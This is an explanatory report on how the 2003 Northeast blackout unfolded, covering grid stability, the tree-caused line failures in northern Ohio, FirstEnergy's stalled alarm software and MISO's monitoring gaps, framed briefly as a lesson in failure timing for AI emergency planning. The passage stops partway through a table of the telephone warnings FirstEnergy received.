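# How fast the 2003 Northeast blackout unfolded, and what its timing says about failures involving AI

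## The blackout in outline, and how a power grid is kept stable

The Northeast blackout of 2003 began a few minutes after 16:00 Eastern Daylight Time (EDT) on 14 August. It hit parts of Ontario in Canada and of eight American states (Connecticut, Massachusetts, Michigan, New Jersey, New York, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Vermont), an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts (MW) of demand. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. Some American customers were without power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts (planned cuts that move from district to district) for more than a week. Estimates of the cost to the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion. Canada's gross domestic product fell 0.7% that August, the country lost 18.9 million working hours, and Ontario's manufacturing shipments dropped by C$2.3 billion.

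These figures come from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the main official account, which the two governments commissioned the day after the failure. The Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) instead put the longest American outages at two days, and some later accounts give a figure of 55 million people. The final report supersedes the interim one, so its figures take precedence where the numbers conflict.

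The blackout grew so large because of how a grid behaves when it loses a part, and because of what its operators could see and do. The weather does not explain its size. The day was hot, about 31°C, but ordinary for August. FirstEnergy, which ran the grid in northern Ohio, served a peak of 12,165 MW, its highest of the year but well under its record of 13,299 MW.

### How power moves through a grid

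Power plants generate electricity at 10,000 to 25,000 volts. Transformers raise the voltage for long-distance transmission, because at a higher voltage the same power needs less current and less energy is lost as heat. Other transformers lower the voltage again near the customers. In northern Ohio, lines at 345 kilovolts (kV, thousands of volts) carried bulk power towards Cleveland and Akron, and a weaker 138-kV network served the two cities. Both networks belong to the Eastern Interconnection, a single synchronised grid that covers the eastern two-thirds of the continental United States and much of Canada. The blackout hit a part of this grid that accounts for about a tenth of its demand.

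Power plants had to generate electricity at the moment customers used it, because in 2003 nobody could store it economically in large quantities. Generators across the interconnection turn in step, at a speed that corresponds to a frequency of 60 cycles per second (60 hertz). The frequency falls when demand exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds demand. Small deviations are normal, but large ones make turbines vibrate and can damage their blades. At very low frequencies, automatic equipment cuts off blocks of customers to prevent a total collapse.

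Operators also cannot choose which lines carry the power. Current divides among all the available paths in inverse proportion to their impedance, the opposition each path offers to alternating current. Some devices can steer the flow, but in 2003 they cost too much for general use. To relieve a heavily loaded line, operators mostly had to raise output at some power plants and lower it at others.

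When a line goes out of service, its load shifts immediately to the remaining lines, without any operator action. Suppose three identical lines carry 300 MW each, 900 MW in total. If one fails, the other two must carry 450 MW each. That is safe if each line can take 500 MW. If each can take only 400 MW, both are overloaded, and losing either would put all 900 MW on the last one.

An overload can cause damage slowly or very fast. A wire that carries more current heats up, stretches and sags towards whatever is below. If it gets too close to a tree, current can arc across the gap and cause a short circuit. Companies therefore give each line a normal rating and often a higher emergency rating, which the line may carry for a limited time. A grid can also lose stability when its generators fall out of step with one another. This can happen within a few cycles, each a sixtieth of a second, or over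 seconds or minutes. In extreme cases the grid then breaks into separate pieces called islands, each of which stays powered only if the supply inside it matches the demand.

Voltage can fail as well, and Cleveland and Akron were vulnerable to this. Electric motors, including those in air conditioners, need reactive power, the energy that builds the magnetic and electric fields in the equipment. Heavily loaded lines also consume it, in proportion to the square of the current, so sending 10% more power takes 21% more reactive power (1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21). Reactive power does not travel far on a busy grid, so plants or other equipment close to a city have to supply it. If they cannot, the voltage sags and may collapse. At 15:05 EDT on 14 August, the Cleveland-Akron area was using 6,715 MW but generating only about 3,000 MW. It had to import the rest, roughly 3,900 MW including line losses.

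### N-1 security and the 30 minutes

Because equipment fails without warning, operators have to run the grid so that it stays within its limits after losing any single line or generator, including the most important one. Engineers call this N-1 security, meaning everything in service minus one. For *n* identical lines that can each carry *R* megawatts, the rule caps the total at (*n* − 1) × *R*. With three lines, a third of the capacity has to go unused on an ordinary day. Real lines differ, so engineers must check the possible losses one at a time. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force did this for 15:05 EDT and concluded that the grid could still have survived any one of more than 800 such losses. The grid was formally secure, but the Task Force also judged that FirstEnergy was operating at the very edge of the standards, with little reactive power in reserve.

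A loss uses up the margin, so operators must find the new worst case and adjust the grid until it could survive that too, as soon as practical and within 30 minutes at most. They might change the output of power plants, cut back sales of power between regions, put equipment back into service or, if nothing else works, disconnect customers.

The rule relies on no second important failure occurring within the half hour. That is reasonable if failures are independent, but the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force pointed out that several failures in one area are probably related, and that planners ought to foresee them. On 14 August a 345-kV line in northern Ohio failed at 15:05:41 EDT. The next failed at 15:32:03, a little over 26 minutes later, when FirstEnergy still had more than three minutes left under the rule. Operators guard against two simultaneous losses (N-2) in a few places,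 such as dense cities or where lines share towers and one lightning strike could take them out together.

### What the control room works with

Operators can't watch thousands of lines and switches directly, so devices at power plants and substations measure voltages, flows and switch positions and send the readings to the control room at intervals ranging from a few seconds to several minutes. Software called the energy management system (EMS) collects these readings, raises alarms and sends commands back to the equipment. An alarm can mean that a switch has opened or closed, or that a measurement has crossed a limit. Operators rely heavily on these alarms, so a silent alarm system is dangerous if they assume that no alarms means no problems. FirstEnergy's alarms failed shortly after 14:14 EDT.

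Raw readings are incomplete, and some are wrong. A state estimator is a program that fits them to a mathematical model of the grid and calculates the voltage at each connection point and the flow on each line, including places that have no meter. Contingency analysis uses those results to calculate what would overload if any one line or generator were lost, which is how operators check N-1 security during the day. Without accurate data on which lines are in service, the state estimator may find no solution, and without a good solution, contingency analysis lacks the input it needs. Many control rooms in 2003 did not use contingency analysis in real time.

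Protective relays act without instructions from a control room. A relay measures the voltage and current at the end of a line. If it detects low voltage with high current, the pattern of a short circuit, it opens circuit breakers to disconnect, or "trip," the line. This can take less than a tenth of a second. Tripping the line protects the equipment but shifts the load to other lines. A very heavy load at depressed voltage can also produce readings like those of a short circuit, which mattered a good deal once the cascade began.

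The last resort is load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to bring demand down to what the grid can deliver. Operators can order it by hand, or automatic equipment can do it when frequency or voltage drops below a set level. Northern Ohio had some equipment that responded to low frequency but little that responded to low voltage.

### Who could order what

North America had about 140 control areas, the parts of the grid that are each balanced and controlled by one organisation. Each area's operator had the first responsibility for keeping it secure. FirstEnergy ran the control area in northern Ohio, which combined four of its seven utility companies. American Electric Power (AEP) ran the area just to the south, and power lines connected the two.

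Above them were 18 reliability coordinators, each overseeing one or more control areas. FirstEnergy's was the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which covered 37 control areas across more than a million square miles. AEP's was PJM Interconnection (PJM), which covered nine. FirstEnergy and AEP were neighbours that shared power lines, but their coordinators had no joint procedure for a problem that one of them noticed in the other's territory.

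The rules came from the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), which the industry set up in 1968 after a Northeast blackout in 1965. In 2003 NERC could audit companies but not penalise them, and it relied on peer pressure and mutual interest. Compliance became mandatory in June 2007, according to Bhatt and Myrda's *10th Anniversary of Great Northeast Blackout*.

The usual remedy for an overloaded line was transmission loading relief, a procedure that reduces scheduled transfers of power between regions. Most requests were for 25 to 50 MW and generally took effect 30 to 60 minutes after being issued. That is too slow for an overload already in progress, which requires load shedding or emergency changes at power plants.

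The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force is not quite consistent about who could order those emergency steps. It states that dispatchers at both FirstEnergy and MISO had the authority and the duty to shed load in an emergency. But it also states that MISO lacked the necessary authority over FirstEnergy, which had not signed MISO's agreement with transmission owners, and that MISO should have issued directives anyway. In practice, MISO owned no lines, so FirstEnergy's control room would have had to carry out any MISO order to cut off customers in Cleveland, and someone there would have had to believe the order was needed.

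### Three speeds

The blackout was sudden for most of the people who lost power, but it developed more gradually on the Ohio grid. Three things need to be timed separately.

*Onset* is when trouble begins and how gradually it builds. The onset on 14 August was a slow phase of nearly four hours, from about 12:15 EDT, when MISO's state estimator stopped giving usable results, to 16:05:57. For most of that time, the right action could still have prevented the blackout.

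*Escalation* is how fast trouble spreads. At 16:05:57 a cascade began, which is a chain of failures in which each loss overloads or destabilises what remains. It lasted about seven minutes, but its pace was uneven. Relatively few lines and generators failed before 16:08:59, and the cascade ended three minutes later.

*Irreversibility* is how soon trouble becomes impossible to prevent or undo. Each responder, human or automatic, has a different point of no return, because an operator who needs half an hour to bring relief runs out of time long before a device that needs a fraction of a second. After the blackout, crews needed up to four days to restore what the grid had lost in minutes.

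The intervals at which the ordinary safeguards worked in 2003 show how much this matters:

| Safeguard | Time or interval |
|---|---|
| Protective relay disconnects a faulty line | Can be under 0.1 second |
| New measurements reach the control room | Every few seconds to several minutes |
| MISO's state estimator runs | Normally every 5 minutes |
| FirstEnergy's state estimator runs | Every 30 minutes |
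| Operators restore N-1 security after a loss | As soon as practical, 30 minutes at most |
| Transmission loading relief takes effect | Usually 30 to 60 minutes |

Each of the last three intervals is longer than the whole cascade, so they suited only the slow phase, and only if someone had noticed it was under way.

People who plan for emergencies involving AI care about the same difference, because it determines whether there is time for a warning or a phone call, or only for an automatic safeguard. A slow onset gives them hours to notice a problem. If the failure then escalates within minutes, a plan that depends on officials phoning one another has to start before anyone is sure there is an emergency.

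## How the lines failed, one by one, between 13:31 and 16:06

### Low voltage at midday and the loss of Eastlake 5

By noon on 14 August, the Cleveland-Akron area was short of reactive power. Rising heat had raised FirstEnergy's daily peak demand by 20% in three days, from 10,095 MW on 11 August, and the company's forecasts were repeatedly too low. Much of the extra demand came from air conditioners, which added to the shortage.

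Several generators and capacitor banks that could have supplied reactive power were out of service. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant (883 MW) had been idle since March 2002 on the federal nuclear regulator's orders. Two smaller units had broken down, Sammis 3 on 12 August and Eastlake 4 on 13 August. FirstEnergy had also disconnected four or five capacitor banks, which supply reactive power without a generator, for routine inspections that utilities normally do outside the peak season. Its operators tried to restore the capacitors at one substation that afternoon but failed.

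Between 13:13 and 13:28 one of those operators telephoned nine power plants to ask for more reactive power. He told most of them that voltages were sagging all over the system, and several replied that they were already at or near their limits. He called the Eastlake plant, on the shore of Lake Erie, at 13:16. Its largest unit, Eastlake 5, was one of Cleveland's main sources of voltage support. The unit shut down at 13:31:34. The plant's operator had been trying to raise its reactive output, and the protection system disconnected it when that output exceeded the unit's capability.

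FirstEnergy had to import the 612 MW that Eastlake 5 had been producing, which increased the load on the lines into Cleveland and Akron. By 15:00 it was importing about 2,575 MW, or 21% of its load. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force called the loss of Eastlake 5 a critical step, although it did not start the blackout. In the investigators' simulations with the unit still running, the grid could lose its first 345-kV line and a further failure would still not cause an overload above emergency limits.

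### Secure until 15:05

Investigators found that the grid was still secure under the N-1 rule after these events. They built a model of the Eastern Interconnection with more than 43,000 connection points and adjusted it until it matched recordings from over 1,500 places at 15:05. In the model, the grid stayed within its limits even without Harding-Chamberlin, the 345-kV line that was about to fail.

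In the first part of the slow phase, which lasted almost three hours from 12:15, conditions were poor but the grid was secure. The second part began at 15:05:41, almost exactly an hour before the cascade, when the Harding-Chamberlin line failed and the grid became insecure. Losing either the Hanna-Juniper line or the Perry nuclear plant, a 1,255-MW unit on Lake Erie, would then have immediately pushed other lines past their emergency ratings.

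N-1 security is a pass-or-fail test, though, and doesn't measure how narrowly a grid passes. With Perry running, demand around Cleveland and Akron could have risen by 625 MW at 15:05 without pulling the voltage below 95% of nominal at Star, a substation where several of the 345-kV lines met. Without Perry, demand could have risen by only about 150 MW, some 2% of the area's load, before voltage collapse became a risk.

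Falling voltage reduces the reactive power that supports it. Capacitors produce reactive power in proportion to the square of the voltage, so a 5% drop in voltage cuts their output by about 10% (0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90). In the Cleveland-Akron area, that would have removed about 330 MVAr (megavolt-amperes reactive, the unit of reactive power). The lines, carrying more current, would have consumed about 250 MVAr more. The combined loss would have been about 580 MVAr, while the area's generators had only about 688 MVAr in reserve, and the Perry plant alone could produce 660 MVAr.

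The verdict of "secure" also depends on the limits used. FirstEnergy accepted voltages as low as 90% of nominal in normal operation, while most of its neighbours set the floor at 95%. Ohio Edison, one of the companies that became FirstEnergy, had used 95% in the 1990s. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that 90% was too low for safe operation in this area. The industry's own investigation, NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, found that FirstEnergy had been operating close to a voltage collapse. It listed this as a deficiency rather than a cause, because the blackout began with lines touching trees, not with a voltage collapse.

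### Three lines and three trees

Harding-Chamberlin was one of four 345-kV lines that brought power to Cleveland from the south. At 15:05:41 it short-circuited to ground through a tree, and its relays disconnected it. It was carrying only 44% of its rating, so the wire would have stayed within its safe temperature even in still air and would not have sagged unusually low.

The investigators used the relay recordings to locate the fault, and a field team found the remains of a felled tree there. The wire hung 14.2 metres above the ground. The remains measured 12.8 metres, but someone had already removed parts of the tree, and the trunk had burn marks. This is good evidence that the tree had grown into the space FirstEnergy was supposed to keep clear.

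The lost line's power moved to the other three southern lines, and Hanna-Juniper took the largest share. At 15:32:03 Hanna-Juniper also hit a tree, while carrying 88% of its rating. A crew clearing vegetation three spans away saw it happen. Photographs show a tree far too tall to be under the line, and the investigators counted at least 20 other trees in the same strip of land.

More than 1,200 MVA (megavolt-amperes, which count real and reactive power together) now had to reach Cleveland by another route. Most of it moved to the line from Star to Juniper. One of the lines supplying Star came from South Canton, at the boundary with AEP's grid. The load on Star-South Canton jumped from about 82% of its normal rating to 120%, an increase of about 46% (120 ÷ 82 ≈ 1.46). The heat produced in a wire grows with the square of the current, so the heating roughly doubled (1.46 × 1.46 ≈ 2.1).

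The new load was still below the line's emergency rating, and the line held for nearly ten minutes. But it had already touched a tree at 14:27:15, when it was carrying less than 55% of its emergency rating, and had disconnected and automatically reconnected. Such contact can burn back the branches, leaving a gap that lets the line keep operating until it sags further. The line tripped and reclosed again at 15:38:48, less than seven minutes after the jump in load, and once more at 15:41:33. Two seconds later, at 93% of its emergency rating, it tripped and did not reconnect.

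A conductor can go from 60°C on a summer morning with some wind to 100°C on a hot, still afternoon. FirstEnergy calculated many of its emergency ratings assuming a wind of 1.9 metres per second, but after 15:00 the wind in parts of the Akron area was between zero and 0.6. A line at 88% or 93% of such a rating may therefore have been hotter, and hung lower, than it would have in the assumed wind.

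The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force accepted that sag may have contributed but blamed the trees for all three failures, since each line was within its emergency rating and should have had clear space below it. This is hard to dispute for Harding-Chamberlin, which was less than half loaded. For the other two lines, the trees made contact possible, and the extra load probably affected when the lines touched them. Lowering the load on Star-South Canton would not have made it safe, because it had already hit a tree at little more than half its emergency rating.

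All three lines failed within 36 minutes. NERC described their loss as "non-random, common mode failures", meaning that they shared one underlying cause, unchecked tree growth. It judged that on a calm day, with the trees properly cleared, the chance of the same three lines failing independently within half an hour would have been extremely small. The N-1 rule relies on lines failing independently, but if the strip of land under one line is neglected, the strips under neighbouring lines are more likely to be neglected too.

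FirstEnergy's recent records gave little warning of this. The company had recorded no sustained outages from trees on these lines since the start of 2001. It flew over each transmission line twice a year and cleared vegetation on a five-year cycle, which was normal for the industry. On the flights in 2001 and 2002, it had found many places that needed clearing. It found fewer in spring 2003, perhaps because the distance between a treetop and a wire is hard to judge from the air.

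### The 138-kV network gives way

Overload did cause the failures that followed. With the larger lines out, power for Cleveland and Akron flowed through the weaker 138-kV network. The loss of Hanna-Juniper had already put three of that network's lines above their normal ratings. The loss of Star-South Canton raised the number of overloaded 138-kV lines to five and also overloaded Sammis-Star, the 345-kV line from eastern Ohio.

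The first 138-kV line to trip, between Pleasant Valley and West Akron, sagged onto a lower-voltage line beneath it at 15:39:17. It reconnected, then tripped and reconnected again at 15:42:05, before failing for good at 15:44:40. Relay records indicate that each of the 138-kV lines eventually sagged far enough to touch something below.

Equipment meant to contain the damage also began to fail. At Canton Central, a substation linking the 345-kV and 138-kV networks, one circuit breaker had operated so many times that it ran low on the compressed air it needed to open. This forced the station's transformers out of service at 15:45:40, cutting another route for power from the 345-kV network to the weaker 138-kV network.

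Seven 138-kV lines failed between 15:39:17 and 15:58:47. At 15:59:00 a faulty circuit breaker at the West Akron substation took out five more at once. Akron and the areas to its west and south began losing power, and some large factories disconnected automatically because their equipment could not tolerate the low voltage. Together, the outages and factory disconnections cut demand by about 600 MW, but each lost line still added to the load on Sammis-Star.

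The voltage at Star shows how the decline progressed. The first three values are measurements and the last two come from the investigators' simulations:

| Time | Event | Voltage at Star, % of nominal |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | Before the afternoon's failures | 98.5 |
| 13:31 | After the loss of Eastlake 5 | 97.3 |
| 15:05 | After the loss of Harding-Chamberlin | 95.9 |
| 15:41 | Just before the final loss of Star-South Canton | 91.7 |
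| 16:05 | Just before the cascade | 90.8 |

FirstEnergy had set its voltage alarms at 92%, so on these figures the voltage at Star had fallen below the alarm level by about 15:41. By then the alarm system had been down for almost an hour and a half. Seconds before the cascade, the voltage was still just above the 90% that the company considered acceptable.

After the line between Cloverdale and Torrey failed at 15:42:53, the 138-kV line from Dale to West Canton was the most heavily loaded on FirstEnergy's system. It carried between 160% and 180% of its normal rating for 23 minutes. After the losses at West Akron, no more 138-kV lines failed for almost seven minutes. Then, at 16:05:55, Dale-West Canton sagged into a tree and tripped. Its load shifted back to what remained of the 345-kV network, where Sammis-Star was already overloaded.

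### Was the cause local or regional?

FirstEnergy disputed that a few lines in Ohio explained the blackout. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, the company complained that the investigators' interim findings of November 2003 neglected underlying causes such as the growing demands on the grid. Its president, Anthony Alexander, said that events on "any one utility system" could not explain the outage. He argued that FirstEnergy had built its lines to serve its own customers, not to be a "superhighway" for power sold over long distances to Canada and elsewhere.

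The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force used the industry's electronic records of power sales between control areas to calculate how much of the load on each line came from power that FirstEnergy was neither buying nor selling. At 15:05 such power made up only 10% of the load on the lines in the Cleveland-Akron area. The share was highest on Star-South Canton, at 18%, or 148 MW. After that line failed, cancelling every outside sale across northeast Ohio would have reduced the load on Sammis-Star by only 59 MW, or about 4%. Regional transfers were heavy that day but within established limits, and the grid had carried similar amounts before.

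FirstEnergy also had reason to know that the area was weak. In 1994 one of its predecessor companies cut power to customers in Cleveland to avoid a voltage collapse. In May 2003 AEP showed FirstEnergy studies in which nine pairs of failures would probably have led to a voltage collapse across northeast Ohio. The two companies found no change to the lines or operating procedures that would control the flow through AEP's vulnerable South Canton transformer that summer. In its own study for the season, FirstEnergy mostly considered single failures and assumed that Davis-Besse would be the only power plant out of service.

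The evidence is strong that the blackout started for local reasons, but FirstEnergy's argument about the condition of the industry holds up better. Between 1986 and 2002, peak demand in the United States grew by 26%, while companies added little transmission capacity beyond the connections to new power plants. The investigators said they had not been able to study the effects thoroughly. At 14:02 that afternoon, a 345-kV line belonging to another utility, Dayton Power and Light, hit a tree in southern Ohio. This had no significant effect on flows or voltages in FirstEnergy's area, but it suggests that poor clearance was a wider problem. A consultants' study for the investigation found that FirstEnergy's tree clearing was about average for the industry and that the average was not good enough.

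Regional power flows mattered more after FirstEnergy had lost its first four 345-kV lines. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that the size and pattern of those flows then affected where the cascade went and how fast it spread.

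## Why nobody in the control room knew

The alarms that should have prompted FirstEnergy's operators to check for line failures stopped shortly after 14:14, about 51 minutes before the first 345-kV line failed. The control-room software, the EMS, still collected accurate readings all afternoon and passed them to MISO and AEP. An operator who opened the right screen could have seen which lines were out. The first recorded sign that anyone in the control room had noticed the alarm failure came at 15:42.

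### How the alarms failed

The EMS was an XA/21, a General Electric (GE) product that FirstEnergy had used since 1995 and last updated substantially in 1998. According to FirstEnergy's own analysis, which the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force relied on, the alarm program stalled while processing one event and never reached the next. New readings collected in its input buffer, the memory where data wait for processing, until the buffer overflowed. After that, no alarm sounded, appeared on a screen or reached the printed log.

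Between 14:20 and 14:25 several remote terminals in substations stopped working. FirstEnergy believed that data waiting to be sent to them had overloaded their buffers as well, though the investigators never established why only some terminals failed. At 14:41 the main server running the alarm program failed because of the stalled program, the backlog for the terminals, or both.

FirstEnergy's standby server took over automatically. A standby server protects well against broken hardware, but this fault was in the software, and the transfer moved the alarm program across still stalled. The backup failed 13 minutes later, at 14:54. Like the three power lines with trees under them, the two servers looked like independent safeguards but shared a cause of failure.

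With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds to do so. Operators often had to go through several layers of screens to find a reading, so even a deliberate search would have been slow. The software that adjusts power plants' output to match demand also stopped, but this apparently didn't contribute to the blackout.

FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the main server at 15:08 with a "warm" reboot, which restarts one machine while the rest of the system keeps running. Diagnostics showed that all the expected programs were running, and the staff concluded that they had fixed the problem. The alarm program was running but still frozen, and nobody asked the operators whether they were receiving alarms. NERC concluded that a full test would have exposed the failure at 15:08, less than three minutes after the Harding-Chamberlin line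 failed and 24 minutes before Hanna-Juniper did.

After an operator finally reported the problem at 15:42, the staff attempted another warm reboot. Both servers were down again from 15:46 to 15:59, which may have slowed the screens again. The staff and operators also discussed a "cold" reboot, which meant shutting down and restarting every computer in the system. They decided against it because the grid was already in a precarious state and the operators would have had even less information until the reboot finished. That night, on a support call with GE, FirstEnergy learned that a cold reboot was the only remedy. It carried one out early on 15 August, and the alarms came back.

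### The race condition

Some people at first suspected Blaster, a computer worm that had begun spreading three days before the blackout. XA/21 did not run on Windows, so Blaster could not have infected it. The first public account of the real fault was Poulsen's *Software bug contributed to blackout* (2004), published on the news site SecurityFocus that February. In it, FirstEnergy's spokesman, Ralph DiNicola, said the fault had never shown up before 14 August.

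GE explained the failure two months later in The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004). About half a dozen GE employees had worked with FirstEnergy and outside consultants to search roughly a million lines of alarm-processing code. They reproduced the failure in a Florida laboratory, but only by adding delays to the program while feeding it alarms. They took about eight weeks to identify the cause as a race condition.

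A race condition is a programming error in which the result depends on the timing of two processes that use the same data. Suppose a counter stands at 10 and two processes each add 1. If they take turns, the counter reaches 12. If both read the 10 before either has written its answer, both write 11 and one addition is lost. Programmers normally prevent this with a lock, which makes the second process wait until the first has finished.

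Mike Unum, a manager at GE Energy, told The Register that a coding error had let two processes write to the same data structure at once. This corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an infinite loop. This can happen, for example, in a list where each entry holds the location of the next. If two processes change the list at the same time, an entry may end up pointing back to an earlier one, and a program working through the list will never reach the end.

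The two processes had to collide within a window of milliseconds, which helps explain why nobody had found the error. Unum said that XA/21 systems had run for more than three million hours without triggering it, and he doubted that more testing would have helped. That record was still consistent with nearly one such failure a year somewhere in the world. By a standard statistical rule, no failures in *N* hours is compatible with a rate of up to about 3/*N*, which here is one failure per million hours. More than 100 utilities used XA/21, and 100 systems running all year accumulate 876,000 hours. The risk also varied from hour to hour, because the error needed an unusual combination of alarms, which is more likely when the grid is in trouble.

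Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, argued that such failures can be avoided. He said makers of critical systems were ignoring extensive research on building robust software, and he compared the case with a small flaw that had spread through AT&T's telephone network in 1990. Tom Kropp of the Electric Power Research Institute agreed with GE and said that no amount of testing will catch every error in complex code. If Kropp is right, utilities have even more reason to check continuously that their alarms still work.

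FirstEnergy was not running the latest release of XA/21, but updating before August would probably have made no difference. ADTmag's *Dont shoot the developer* (2004) refers to an "unpatched bug", but GE produced its patch only that autumn, after finding the error, and sent it to every XA/21 customer.

GE Energy also disputed how much its software mattered. In a press statement of 13 February 2004, it conceded that the program "did not trigger the alarm processing" but said that operators still had access to accurate information (GE Energy, 2004). The investigators' findings support the claim about access, but using the information without alarms would have meant repeatedly scanning many displays by hand, and the operators had no reason to start. NERC declined to list "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. It looked for causes in the decisions of people and organisations, such as FirstEnergy's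 failure to provide any way to detect that the alarm system had stopped working.

### Why silence looked like safety

FirstEnergy had not set up its alarm system to warn operators if the system itself stopped working, so a failed alarm system and a healthy grid looked the same from their desks.

The silence itself could have shown that the alarm system had failed, because alarms also report routine events. NERC noted that scores of them would normally have printed during the roughly 90 minutes of silence. If "scores" means 40, and they arrived at random at a steady rate, the chance of receiving none in 15 minutes would be about one in 800 (e^(−40 × 15/90) ≈ 0.0013). Real alarms come in bunches, so quiet spells are more common than this suggests. Even so, a timer that went off after 15 minutes without an alarm would have alerted FirstEnergy by about 14:30, more than half an hour before it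 lost the Harding-Chamberlin line.

The computer staff had better information than the operators. The EMS paged them automatically when the remote terminals failed and again when each server failed. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found no indication that the staff told the control room when they began work on the servers at 14:54 or when they restarted one at 15:08. They had no formal procedure for telling the operators. FirstEnergy maintained that the staff did not know the alarms were dead until 15:42. But they would have known that losing both servers meant losing alarm processing, even if they wrongly believed the restart had brought it back.

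The operators had some clues of their own. At 14:19 and 14:25, callers spoke to the control room about three remote terminals that had stopped working. At 14:32, scheduling staff mentioned that totals on their screens were not updating. Pen-and-paper charts on the wall normally traced the load on lines such as Star-South Canton. The paper kept scrolling, but the pens drew flat lines at the last valid reading. The investigators found no sign that an operator had noticed or reported this, although someone mentioned "flatlining" in a recorded conversation at 15:01.

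FirstEnergy's control room had no map board, a wall display of the major lines and plants that many other control rooms had. A board that updated automatically might have shown operators that a line was out of service, even without an alarm.

FirstEnergy's operators also had contingency analysis. It had given trouble since the company installed it in 1995, so staff ran it by hand when someone had a question about the state of the grid. The program was probably running on 14 August, but nobody consulted it that afternoon. Steve Morgan, the FirstEnergy vice president in charge of electric operations, told investigators that his operators had "all the tools and all the information" for such an analysis.

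Operators tended not to share what they knew. The operator responsible for voltages, who had spent the early afternoon asking power plants for help, sat across the hall from the operators responsible for the lines. Operators kept separate handwritten logs, and FirstEnergy had no systematic way of briefing the staff who came on shift. The western desk's log has an entry about the loss of alarms at 14:14. EZ-pdh's *Systems Failure Anatomy of a Blackout*, a copy of NERC's technical analysis, treats the entry as a later addition that refers back to the last alarm received. If it had been written at 14:14, it would show that someone knew about the failure then. The eastern desk's log first mentions the failure at 15:45.

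Investigators disagreed about how much poor communication among the operators mattered. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force called the lack of information sharing the most critical factor in the delay. NERC listed poor communication in the control room as a contributing factor, but judged that improving it would not have prevented the blackout. NERC's judgement seems right for the period before 15:35, when the operators had only a few scattered hints to share. After that, several people each knew about part of the same problem, and sharing what they knew would have helped more.

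### What MISO could not see

MISO was supposed to monitor FirstEnergy's grid from outside, but its own tools had failed two hours before FirstEnergy's alarms did, for unrelated reasons. At 12:12, a 230-kV line belonging to another utility, Cinergy, went out of service. MISO's state estimator had no automatic link to that line's status, so its model still treated the line as in service. From about 12:15, the estimator's results no longer matched the measurements.

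An analyst switched off the trigger that ran the program every five minutes so he could work on the problem. He corrected the model by hand and had a good result by 13:00, but he forgot to switch the trigger back on and went to lunch.

MISO discovered this at about 14:40 and restored the trigger, but by then the model also wrongly showed the Stuart-Atlanta line in service. That line, owned by Dayton Power and Light, had failed at 14:02 after hitting a tree in southern Ohio. It was in PJM's territory, and MISO had no automatic link to it either. MISO's staff checked an industry database of outages but found no record of the failure, because Dayton had not yet posted it. The database's rules allowed 24 hours.

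At 15:09 an engineer at MISO suspected that the Stuart-Atlanta line was the problem, but an operator there wrongly told him it was in service. He spent another 20 minutes trying to make the model work on that assumption. At about 15:29 MISO telephoned PJM, which confirmed that the line was out. After the model was corrected, contingency analysis produced a result at 15:41. The state estimator and contingency analysis were fully automatic again at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade.

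Forgetting to turn the trigger back on did no harm at first, since the grid was still secure, but it hid the second error. With the trigger on, the program would have failed again within minutes of 14:02. If the repair had then taken about an hour, as it eventually did, MISO could have had working tools at around 15:08, shortly after FirstEnergy lost the Harding-Chamberlin line. This is only a rough guide to how much the mistake delayed the repair, because losing the next line might have made the model fail again.

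MISO did receive signals when FirstEnergy's circuit breakers opened, but they identified only the breaker. An operator had to look up which line the breaker belonged to, and often then had to match the line to a "flowgate", a line or group of lines that MISO monitored as a likely bottleneck. Operators could not click on the alarm to see these details. MISO missed the signal from the Harding-Chamberlin line, which was not one of its flowgates, and learned that the line had failed only when it reviewed the breaker log that evening.

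A separate tool monitored the flowgates, but it took its outage information from the same slow database, so it also listed Harding-Chamberlin as in service. NERC found that, with the right data, the tool would have shown by 15:10 that a failure of Hanna-Juniper would overload the neighbouring line from Star to Juniper. Hanna-Juniper failed 22 minutes after that.

The official account of MISO's tools is not entirely consistent. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force states that the tools were of no effective help until after 15:41, but also that MISO's contingency analysis showed several hundred violations at around 15:00, some of them on FirstEnergy's grid. If there was a list of several hundred violations, its length may have made it hard to use.

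AEP could see more of the problem because its contingency analysis covered some lines into Star. At about 15:33, AEP found that losing Sammis-Star would push Star-South Canton past its emergency rating. Two minutes later it asked PJM to arrange 350 MW of transmission loading relief, at least seven times the size of most requests. The operators tried to find out why so much relief was suddenly necessary, but neither AEP nor PJM knew that Hanna-Juniper had failed at 15:32. They were still discussing the options when Star-South Canton failed too.

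### The telephone calls

With the alarms dead, outside callers became the control room's main source of news about its own grid. These were the principal warnings:

| Time | Caller | Message | FirstEnergy's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:32 | AEP | Star-South Canton had tripped and reconnected at 14:27 | Saw nothing at its own end; operators discussed it at 14:51 but did not pursue it |
| 15:19 | AEP | Relay evidence from the substation confirmed the trip | Had received no alarms, so saw no problem |
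| About 15:35 | Mansfield power plant, a dispatcher, and FirstEnergy's control centre in Reading, Pennsylvania | Voltage spikes, a "bump" and activated fault recorders | Began to suspect trouble, but not on its own grid |
| 15:36, 15:42 and 15:46 | Perry nuclear plant | Spikes and swings; by the third call the unit was close to shutting down | At first, "somebody else's problem" |
| 15:36 | MISO | Star-Juniper would overload if Hanna-Juniper failed | Neither side knew at the start of the call that Hanna-Juniper had already failed |
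| 15:45 | Tree-clearing crew | A tree had caused a fault on the line from Eastlake to Juniper | Could see power flowing on that line |
| 15:45 | AEP | Star-South Canton was out and other lines were overloaded | Checked the breakers and accepted the report |
| 15:56 | PJM | Sammis-Star was above its emergency limit | Could not confirm it and thought AEP had lost equipment |

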